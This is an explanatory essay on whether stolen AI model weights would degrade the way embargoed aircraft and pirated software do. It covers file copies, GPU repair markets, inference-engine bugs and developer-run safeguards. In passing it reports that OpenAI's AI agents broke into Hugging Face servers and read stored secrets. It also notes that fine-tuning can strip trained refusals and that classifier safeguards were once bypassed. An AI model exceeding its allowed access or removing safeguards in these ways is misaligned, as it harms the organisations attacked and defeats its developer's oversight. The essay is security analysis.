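# Stolen AI Model Weights Compared with Embargoed Aircraft and Pirated Software

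## Stolen model weights and the comparison with orphaned technology

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine what it does. The developer stores them in one or more files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. Security specialists therefore worry about theft, above all by governments. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society rank what most needs doing. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets highest for importance.

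Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have a product that its developer refuses to support, much like the users of orphaned technology, who no longer get parts, updates or advice from the maker. Iran kept American fighter jets flying for decades after the United States cut off support, and many people have run pirated software without the vendor's updates. Both cases suggest that a stolen model would get worse, or riskier for its user, over the years. If so, some of the damage to the developer would fade with time; otherwise, the loss would be closer to permanent.

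### What the file contains and what it lacks

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes text in short pieces called tokens, with about four tokens for every three English words. Software converts the tokens into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Later rounds of training shape the model's answers, including which requests it refuses. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in service. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes inference (running a trained model) as using files that "remain unchanged across millions of requests".

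A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. In its study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the range of terabytes and expected it to grow. It considered this size a small advantage for defenders, since a transfer that large is easier to spot.

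A file of model weights can't produce output by itself. Whoever runs it has to know the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers and the operations that connect them. The inference engine, the software that loads the weights onto chips and does the arithmetic, has to match that architecture. The user must also format the input text as the developer did in training, including the markers that show where a user's message begins, and choose settings such as how much randomness to use in picking each token. These parts, along with the chips and any surrounding checks, make up the serving stack, which is everything needed to run a model for users.

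For the largest models, the chips alone are a major expense. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The article notes that people ordinarily use models of this size through specialised providers, even when the weights are public. A state can buy that hardware, but a small criminal group would probably have to rent it, and the owner might ask questions.

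### What a thief gets

Of everything an AI company might lose, RAND chose to study the weights because a model costs far more to train than to run, which gives thieves a reason to steal it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not including the data and research behind them. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, but the argument depends on the gap between the two costs, not the exact amounts.

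According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the architecture to get a working model. RAND did not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know. An engineer can memorize it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from how the weights are laid out. Sella Nevo, who worked on the study, added some skill in machine learning to the list in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights.

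The thief does not get the developer's later corrections or successor models, or access to the staff who remember why the model behaves oddly in some situations. Training data and training code are separate from the weight file, so the thief has them only if the intrusion also reached them.

External safeguards, meaning the filters, monitoring and account checks that a developer runs around a model, also stay with the developer. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with the file, but Nevo pointed out that fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's weights, can remove them. This already weakens the comparison with aircraft, because an airline that loses Boeing's support loses things it wants, while a thief without the AI developer's support loses some things it wants and some restrictions it would rather not have.

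News reports also use "stolen" for models that have been distilled, which means that a company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies said in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A firm that distils ends up with new weights that reproduce part of what the original can do. It also has its own architecture, training code and engineers who know the new model, so that model is not orphaned. Someone who steals weights has the original model, including any faults, but none of the people who built it.

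### The record so far

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. This does not count the leaks of two well-known models in 2023 and 2024.

Several break-ins have occurred in the year since then, but news coverage up to early December 2026 includes no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. The group gained use of the model, but not a copy of it. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* ranks the incident among the most significant at the company. Over the summer OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs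 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. According to Axios, they obtained code, credentials and some internal data.

This silence is weak evidence, because a spy service has good reason to keep a theft quiet and the victim may not notice. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. A group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them, and the public still does not know everything they copied.

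The defences are also too weak to rule out a theft. RAND grades the protection of weights on five levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 5, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or below the third. That may be enough against criminals but could fall short against a capable state, as Anthropic conceded in its August risk report. The companies have begun recruiting from American intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). So a theft is plausible, and may have happened, but outsiders cannot study one.

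### The two precedents

The United States sold F-14 Tomcat fighters to Iran under the shah in the 1970s, then cut off parts and technical help after the 1979 revolution. Iran stripped some of the jets to keep others flying, bought parts through smugglers and learned to make some itself, and it still had some F-14s in the air more than forty years later. Russia's airlines faced a similar problem in 2022, when Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine led Boeing and Airbus to stop providing parts and support for several hundred of their jets. The airlines kept flying them with parts from third countries, grounded aircraft and domestic workshops. In both cases the buyers had the aircraft and knew how to operate them, but were short of the parts and engineering advice needed to keep them safe.

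Pirated software goes wrong in a different way, often by missing security updates. An illegal copy of an operating system runs as well as a paid one on the day it is installed, and the program itself never wears out. But people keep finding security holes in it, and the vendor keeps releasing patches. Users of pirated copies often turn updates off because they fear an update will detect the copy, so their machines keep holes that the vendor fixed long ago. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It hit licensed and unlicensed machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Those machines were running the same software as in March, but they now faced different attackers.

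Anyone who reasons from these cases to a stolen AI model takes some assumptions along, usually without stating them:

1. The thing decays. Aircraft parts crack and wear with use, so a fleet without support shrinks even if nobody attacks it.
2. Dangers accumulate, and only the maker can fix them. Here the pirated copy is the better model: attackers learn more every month, and the vendor is the one with the source code.
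3. Inspection can find the defects. A mechanic can check a wing for cracks and a programmer can read code line by line. A weight file is a very long run of numbers, and it is far from obvious what an inspector should look for.
4. Units are scarce. Iran could not replace a Tomcat that crashed. Pirated software already breaks this assumption, which is a hint that the two precedents should not simply be added together.
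5. The thing stays useful for decades. An old airliner still gets passengers to where they are going, whatever Boeing has built since.

The following sections test each of these assumptions in turn, and they matter to different people. If a weight file does not decay, that is bad for the developer and for anyone the thief means to harm. If nobody can inspect it properly, that is a problem for the thief too. The importance of the last assumption also depends on who stole the model, as Nevo said when Rodriguez suggested that a stolen model would soon be out of date. He thought its age would matter in a race between countries for the best technology, though a theft might still be worth years of progress. It would not matter to someone who wants to do one terrible thing with the model, even if a better one were on sale elsewhere.

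### Open-weight models as a stand-in

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Their users are in much the same position as a thief, because they hold the file and can run it on machines they choose. The developer cannot recall it and, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot ensure that anyone adopts a corrected version. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an everyday example of running a model independently of its developer. The company used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure for its forensic analysis, so none of the attackers' data left its systems.

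Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier to be informative. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that by October, researchers saw China's embrace of open weights as narrowing its gap with the United States.

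The comparison with open-weight models overstates a thief's prospects in one respect. A developer that publishes weights wants people to use them, so it normally releases the architecture and prompt format too, often with inference code, and it may give advice on hardware, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3. Volunteers and companies then adapt their inference engines to the model, sometimes with the developer's help. An open-weight model therefore runs well on other people's machines partly because its developer still supports it. Someone who had only the file of a closed model would start with much less and could hardly ask for help on a public forum.

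A state thief might have more than the file, though, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. An intruder who can get terabytes of weights out of a company can presumably also get the far smaller documents and code that explain them. RAND judged the architecture harder to secure than the weights. In a smaller break-in in 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A thief with this kind of material could know more about the model than any open-weight user knows about theirs, because developers rarely publish their training code, let alone their internal notes on what goes wrong.

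## Why aircraft wear out and weight files do not

Flying damages an aircraft, so its owner needs a steady supply of parts. Every time an airliner climbs, cabin pressure stretches its metal skin, which relaxes again on the way down. One cycle does no visible harm, but stress concentrates around rivet holes and scratches, and after thousands of flights a tiny crack can start there. Engineers call this fatigue and describe the crack's growth with Paris's law, da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where a is the crack's length, N is the number of cycles, and C and m are constants for the material. ΔK is the swing in stress at the crack's tip, which increases with the square root of the crack's length. If m is 4, a crack that has doubled in length grows four times as fast. Eventually the remaining metal can't carry the load, and the part breaks.

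The maker tries to have a cracked part removed before it breaks. It calculates how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to the size that breaks the part, and schedules inspections often enough to catch it in between. Some parts have a life limit instead. For example, an airline must scrap a turbine disc after a fixed number of flights, even if it looks perfect. Corrosion, worn seals and ageing electronics require further maintenance. According to *Clipped Wings* (Salisbury, 2023), a study of air forces under arms embargoes, the F-14 needed 50 hours of maintenance for every hour in the air.

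An operator who can't buy a part can take it from another aircraft. A mechanic can make one working jet from one with a broken radar and another with a broken engine. Air forces that aren't under embargo do this too. This works well at first because each stripped aircraft provides many good parts. But the same parts tend to fail across the fleet, so the donors run out of those first. In 1984 an American assessment found that Iran had 150 fighters out of action, most of them stripped, and had nearly used up the spares they could provide.

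### The hazard rate

Reliability engineers describe ageing with the hazard rate, the chance that something still working fails in the next unit of time. A common formula for it comes from the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

h(t) = (k/L)(t/L)^(k−1)

Here t is the age of the unit and L sets the timescale, since about 63% of units have failed by age L. The exponent k determines how the risk changes with age. If k is below 1, the risk falls with age, as happens when a few units leave the factory with defects and fail early. If k equals 1, the risk stays at 1/L, so an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next month than a new one. If k is above 1, the risk rises with age because units wear out. With k = 3, a part is four times as likely to fail in the next month as it was at half its present age.

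When maintenance crews replace a part such as a turbine disc, the new part starts at age zero, so an old airliner can consist largely of young parts. Without spares, the installed parts all keep aging.

However, a fleet can shrink badly even at a constant rate. If a fleet started with 79 aircraft, the number of F-14s that Iran received, and lost 5% of those remaining each year to stripping for parts, about 10 would be left after 40 years (79 × 0.95^40).

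### Iran's Tomcats and Russia's airliners

The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* reports that the aviation historian Tom Cooper thought Iran had ten working Tomcats just before the war of 2026, the same number as in the example. The match does not validate the example, which uses a convenient rate, and the real fleet declined much less steadily. In September 1980 only 40% of the Tomcats were ready to fly. Four years later the CIA considered 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 operational. Yet estimates from the 1990s onwards put about two dozen in flyable condition, although fewer could carry out a full mission.

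Some of that recovery may only reflect differences in definition. But a grounded jet can fly again once it gets the part it needs, and Iran kept finding parts. The shah had ordered spares and replacement engines for ten years, and Salisbury quotes an American official who said in 1989 that the Iranians were constantly finding warehouses full of them. A smuggling ring with insiders on three American aircraft carriers over-ordered about $25 million of F-14 parts for Iran. The aircraft that still flew had also changed since Iran bought them. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) says only some jets in the fleet had fully working radars, and gives estimates of airworthy Tomcats from a handful to as many as 25. Air strikes destroyed several at Isfahan in March 2026, so we cannot know how long the fleet would otherwise have lasted.

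Russia's airlines have had less time to wear out their aircraft. *Великий почин* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, reported in June 2026 that 130 airliners were out of service at the country's largest carriers, or 19.3% of their fleets, counting Russian-built aircraft. According to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026), the state-controlled Aeroflot group had about a tenth of its aircraft on the ground, which experts consider normal, while the other carriers had 93 out of 322. Experts told Kommersant that this was not a bad result after more than four years of sanctions. But by October Moscow had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

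Some of the newest jets in Russia have done worst. An old Boeing 737 with ordinary wear is apparently easier to maintain there than a newer Airbus that needs its manufacturer's support. Pobeda, a low-cost airline in the Aeroflot group, had all 42 of its 737s flying. S7, the largest private carrier, had a third of its fleet grounded, mostly because of the Pratt & Whitney engines on its Airbus A320neos. Pratt & Whitney had found a flaw in the metal of certain engine parts, which had to be removed and inspected early. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia’s Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025) reported that Russian airlines had 34 of their 66 A320neo-family jets out of service by January 2025. The flaw had nothing to do with sanctions, but the overhauls take place abroad, and CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) says that sanctions have made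 them impossible.

The head of Russia's aviation regulator expected 339 aircraft to retire by 2030, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia’s aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft*. Ukraine has an interest in bad news about Russian aviation, but even by its account, only about 109 of those aircraft are foreign ones that Russia can't fully service. The other 230 are Soviet models between 40 and 60 years old, so the forecast partly reflects age.

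Accident figures are harder to interpret. *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2025) relayed a count of more than 800 equipment malfunctions from January to late November, against just over 200 in the same months of 2024. But JACDEC, which compiles aviation safety data, recorded no comparable jump, with an average of 66 incidents a year since 2022 and a little over 60 by October 2025, according to *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as It Seems* (The Moscow Times, 2026). The two counts measure different things, and the second article attributes part of the increase since 2022 to more open reporting.

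Weak operators also have accidents for reasons other than sanctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) points out that Russia's safety record was far worse than that of developed countries for years before the invasion. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's regulators seen as factor in crashes*, an airline executive blamed most of Iran's trouble on human error, mainly by pilots. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* argues that Iran had a chance to buy hundreds of new jets after the nuclear deal lifted many sanctions in 2016, but that officials preferred second-hand purchases because these paid better commissions. The same article concedes that few of the new deals went through, partly because banks still saw Iran as risky, so sanctions were still part of the problem.

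Iraq was not under embargo, but its air force came to look much like one that was. Salisbury describes how the country's F-16s and other Western aircraft deteriorated in the early 2020s after contractors left for security reasons and spares ran short. Corruption also contributed. Good engineers can reduce the effects of a real embargo, so a fleet's condition depends on its operator as well as on whether the maker still supports it.

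### Copies of a file

Each flight cycle wears an aircraft, but running a model doesn't change its weight file, so the billionth answer comes from exactly the same numbers as the first. The software around the model can go wrong, but that doesn't alter the file.

However, drives can break, and occasionally a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. A flipped bit often has little effect. In bfloat16, a common format that uses 16 bits for each weight, flipping the last bit changes the weight by less than 1%. But flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by more than 10^38, which would probably turn the model's output into nonsense.

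Owners detect such errors with a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits from a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. The chance that a damaged file matches by accident is about 1 in 10^77. The owner calculates the checksum once, stores it safely and repeats the calculation on every copy. If the numbers match, the copy is identical to the original and will work the same way on the same equipment, even after many generations of copying.

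The developer of a closed model has no reason to publish its checksum, which makes it slightly harder for a thief to verify a stolen copy. An intruder could calculate the checksum inside the developer's network before taking the file. Otherwise the thief has to run the model and judge from its answers whether it arrived intact. After that, the thief can calculate a checksum from the copy and use it to detect further damage.

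Keeping the file for decades then mostly requires several copies. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three copies has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. An owner who checks the copies every year and replaces any bad one has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing the model over 40 years. If the owner never checks them, each copy has a 33% chance of failing within 40 years, and the chance of losing all three is about 3.6%.

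This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A fire can destroy three drives in one building. Someone can delete every copy with the same mistaken command, or lose the only key to three encrypted files. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and a thief is more likely to lose a stolen model this way than through three unrelated breakdowns. A careful thief would keep the copies in different places, under different people's control. That might make the theft harder to keep secret, since the police or a rival could find any one of the extra copies.

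The drives do age, and their k may well be above 1. But copying a two-terabyte model onto an ordinary hard drive takes only about three hours, so the owner can move the file every few years, long before the old drive becomes unreliable. The risk to the file therefore need not rise with its age. An air force has no comparably quick way to move an old Tomcat into a new airframe.

### The chips do wear out

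Models run on physical machines, which age much as aircraft do. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, heats up under load and cools afterwards. Its materials expand and contract by different amounts, which can eventually crack the solder joints. This is also fatigue, caused by temperature changes instead of changes in cabin pressure. Fans wear out too, and memory develops faults.

The best-known failure count comes from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one for every 2,100 GPU-days. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 59% to the GPUs in particular, including their memory. All the GPUs were working on a single job, so a fault in one could stop the rest, and the job was interrupted every three hours on average.

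Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a model, so interruptions are rarer. At Meta's rate, a group of sixty-four accelerators, enough for Kimi K3, would have an interruption about once every 33 days. Many interruptions need only a restart, and users might not notice one if a second group of chips were running the same model.

But Meta's chips were fairly new and sat in a professional data centre. Rougher but more recent evidence comes from China, where some chips are under an embargo like the aircraft. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 there in 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace them. In BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), industry sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. Some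 of the chips had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often, as expected if k is above 1.

Meta's figures work out at one fault per ten years of GPU running time, which sounds much better than two to five years. The two estimates may not conflict. Meta tracked its chips for less than two months, and if the fault rate rises with age, most faults would come later. The people quoted in the Chinese case also mostly see faulty chips, because they work in repair, and a repair firm has no reason to play down demand.

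Around a dozen specialist companies were repairing AI chips by July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg. The companies diagnosed faults in circuit boards and memory, repaired fans and replaced broken parts. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years, took on AI chips in late 2024 and was soon repairing up to 500 a month. It had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could check repairs under the conditions of a customer's data centre. Another company handled up to 200 chips a month.

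The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) to repair a GPU, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. On the most pessimistic estimate, every chip needs a repair every two years, so a group of 64 GPUs would need 32 repairs a year, costing about $90,000 at the first company's highest price. A new server with only eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost more than 3 million yuan (over $400,000) in China at the time. Nvidia called the use of restricted chips without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but customers evidently find it worthwhile, since they pay for 500 repairs a month. Chinese tenders show that the government and the military have bought banned chips too.

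The lesson from aircraft does apply to a thief's hardware, which needs spares, repairs and eventually replacements. But the developer of the stolen model usually supplies none of these. Grumman built the Tomcat and employed the engineers who knew how to maintain it, so Iran lost the aircraft's maker and much of its upkeep at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to help a thief, but the thief's Nvidia chips will keep working, and a replacement can come from Nvidia, a smuggler or a repair shop. The replacement may not have to be an Nvidia chip. Huawei sells less powerful AI chips in China, and another make will do if it has enough memory and the thief can get the software to run on it. Google is a partial exception because it designs chips for its own models, but the weights are still numbers that other chips can multiply.

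Losing a chip also does less harm than losing an aircraft part. A jet with one failed engine component stays on the ground, while a data centre that loses a tenth of its GPUs can still answer most of its users. The remaining chips must still hold the whole model between them, however, and the weights of a two-terabyte model alone fill the memory of 25 H100s. With fewer chips, the thief would have to compress the weights or keep some of them in slower memory.

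Chipmakers and the governments that control their exports therefore have more power over a thief's hardware than the model's developer does. They can make chips scarce and expensive for a whole country, even before a theft. A thief in a country with free access to the chip market would be little affected, but one in China would have to rely partly on smugglers and shops like those in Shenzhen.

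## Running a model without its maker's software and know-how

A thief with working chips and an intact file still needs software to turn the weights into answers. The developer builds this software alongside the model and tests the two together. Anyone else has to rebuild or adapt it, and many mistakes in doing so produce no error message but make the model seem less capable than it is.

### From question to answer

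The prompt template first adds markers to a request to show who is speaking, and a final marker to show that it is the model's turn. A model may still answer if the format is wrong, but the effect is hard to predict. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small models on job applications. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a measure of how valid its judgements were rose from 0.622 to 0.781 when it got its own template instead of plain text. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), all six models did worse at maths with their templates than without.

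Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each. The weights contain what the model has learned about token 5,000, for example, but a separate file contains the table that links that number to a piece of text. With the wrong table, the model's input and output would be gibberish, so a thief would at least notice the mistake.

The inference engine then puts the numbers through the model's layers, and errors here can be hard to spot. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular open-source engine, when running Google's Gemma 3. Some of Gemma's layers use only the most recent part of the text, and vLLM handled this limit wrongly. When a user asked for the price of a food delivery, the model correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for cookies, but then added these up as 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100 instead of $29.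 Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30%. Nothing crashed, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

Chips also round numbers, and the error depends on the number format and even on the order in which the engine adds them. If the model gives one token a probability of 40% and another 38%, an error that raises the second by a tenth, to 41.8%, makes it the top choice, and every later token is then based on different text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the part of an engine that handles attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. This changed the output for 39% to 55% of prompts, although a different answer is often just as good.

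The settings matter too. An engine turns the model's score z for each possible token into a probability:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, which makes the output more predictable. Another setting limits the length of each answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 93.18% of the school maths problems Verma gave it. With 256 tokens it solved about half, because it often ran out of space before reaching the answer, and with 8 tokens it solved almost none.

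Finally, a parser reads the model's output. To use a tool such as web search, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and inputs. If the parser doesn't recognise the call, the tool doesn't run, even if the request was sensible.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes having trouble at several of these steps while trying to run Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM. Moonshot had published a test of about 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, the model responded with 1,286 tool calls, all valid. When the engineer ran the same test on vLLM with the published weights, the model made 218.

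Most of the failures came from how the prompt was formatted. Kimi K2's formatting code adds the marker for the model's turn only if the engine passes it a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only options that the code explicitly declares, and this code accepted the option without declaring it. vLLM therefore dropped the option without warning, and the prompt ended after the user's message. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. The engineer found the problem by formatting the prompts outside vLLM, which fixed most of the failures.

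A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. Some messages in them had no text, and vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty entry. Kimi K2's template was written for text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The third fault was in vLLM's parser. Moonshot labels each tool call in the form "functions.name:number", such as "functions.search:2". If earlier calls in the conversation had other kinds of labels, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2", for example. Because the dot was missing, the parser threw away a call that was otherwise fine.

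Moonshot helped with all three. It changed the files that accompany the weights so that vLLM would recognise the option and the template could handle lists. It also explained where the odd labels came from. Moonshot's own service avoids them by rewriting every old label before the model sees it, and the company advised other operators to do the same. The engineer also proposed changes to vLLM, including a more tolerant parser.

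After Moonshot's fixes, the number of valid tool calls more than quadrupled. vLLM's post gives 1,007 in its results table and 971 in the text, perhaps from two different runs. But the model also made more than 300 invalid calls. Some were to tools that weren't available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model pick only tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no such component, though Moonshot was working with vLLM's developers to add one. The model's perfect record on Moonshot's service therefore depended partly on software that did not come with the weights.

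A thief couldn't have asked Moonshot for help, but could probably have managed most of the repairs alone. The engineer found the first two faults independently, and anyone can edit the template. Moonshot's documentation gave the correct format for the labels. The figure of 1,286 would have been the hardest thing to replace, because without it 218 calls might have looked like the model's normal behaviour. Someone who had stolen a closed model could get a similar target by paying for the developer's service and sending it the same requests, as long as the developer still offered that model.

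Moonshot later released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why. Users of another model, K2 Thinking, had often reported strange test scores, and many of these users had chosen the wrong settings. Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones, including a temperature of 1. But it also found widespread differences between its service and those of other companies, and it feared that users would blame the model for a host's mistakes.

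The verifier has six parts, each meant to expose particular faults. One is a maths test with very long answers, which catches memory errors and damage from compression that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also lets hosting companies try new models before release. Its announcement says that the weights are open and that "the knowledge to run them correctly must be too."

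A developer can also train a model to be less sensitive to format. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different family of models, describes training with nine combinations of tool formats so that the model would not depend on one. A company that runs a model only on its own software has less reason to do this, so a stolen closed model might be more sensitive to format than an open-weight one.

### The same weights on different software

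Kimi K2 was a bad case. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) gives a better idea of the usual differences. It tested five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion weights on five engines, with Hugging Face's Transformers software as a reference. The tests used the same weights, prompts, settings and type of GPU on every engine, and always picked the most likely token. The biggest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model. It solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference software, but only 61.9% on Ollama, an engine popular with home users.

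Most gaps were much smaller. In half of the 20 combinations of model and test, the best and worst scores were less than 3.2 points apart. Only one other gap exceeded ten points, and Ollama had the lowest score there too. Some engines beat the reference. Qwen3 4B got 38.9% of a set of hard science questions right on llama.cpp and 35.9% on the reference, a difference of only six questions out of 198.

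Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to small numerical changes caused by making the model run faster. A thief who chose an engine carefully and checked its defaults would probably lose only a few points. The share of adversarial prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's refusals varied by 8.9 points between engines, so even safety behaviour that a developer trains into the weights depends somewhat on the software.

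Companies that host open-weight models can also save money by compressing them. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On problems from AIME 2025, an American school maths competition, scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives 12.5.

The low scores came from services that stored numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The six services that did so scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME than the other 13, and 5.5 points lower on a second maths test. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 9 points is about three of them. A thief short of memory may have to compress a model in the same way, and these figures suggest a modest loss on hard problems. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts also differ in ways compression doesn't explain, such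 as how much text they accept and how they report errors.

To find out what causes such problems, Gu and colleagues searched the public bug reports of vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang, for silent errors, in which the engine keeps running but gives worse output. They classified 70 cases that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower test score with text that looked normal. Other models produced nonsense or broken tool calls, or gave different answers to the same input.

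About 31% of the causes were in the engine's general machinery, 19% in rounding, roughly a quarter in the code for a particular model, and another quarter in kernels, the small programs that run on the chip itself. A thief who uses a public engine benefits whenever someone else reports and fixes a general fault. But nobody else has the stolen model, so the thief has to find faults in the code for it without help.

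### The developer's own mistakes

Even developers, with the people who built the model on staff, make these mistakes. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic eventually found three bugs in its serving software. According to InfoQ (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. In another, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output for more than a week. In the third, a compiler, which translates code for the chip, mishandled the step that selects the most likely tokens.

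Each bug produced different symptoms on different types of server, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users saw strange characters and broken code, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. The company's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the case five days later.

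Quality fell again in 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the software around the model, which the company resolved by 20 April. Anthropic had many customers who noticed and complained, but a thief who keeps the model secret would have few users, and they might not know how good its answers should be.

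### Safeguards that stay behind

Some of the missing software, such as safeguards against misuse, is no loss to a thief. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it, while organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply.

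Anthropic explained how this works when it launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to distil the model. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Mythos 5, without those safeguards, had what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The same weights could therefore be useless to an attacker or the best available, depending on whether the classifiers are running.

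Anthropic can improve these programs without changing the weights. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company added a classifier to Fable 5 after a technique for bypassing its safeguards led to American export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

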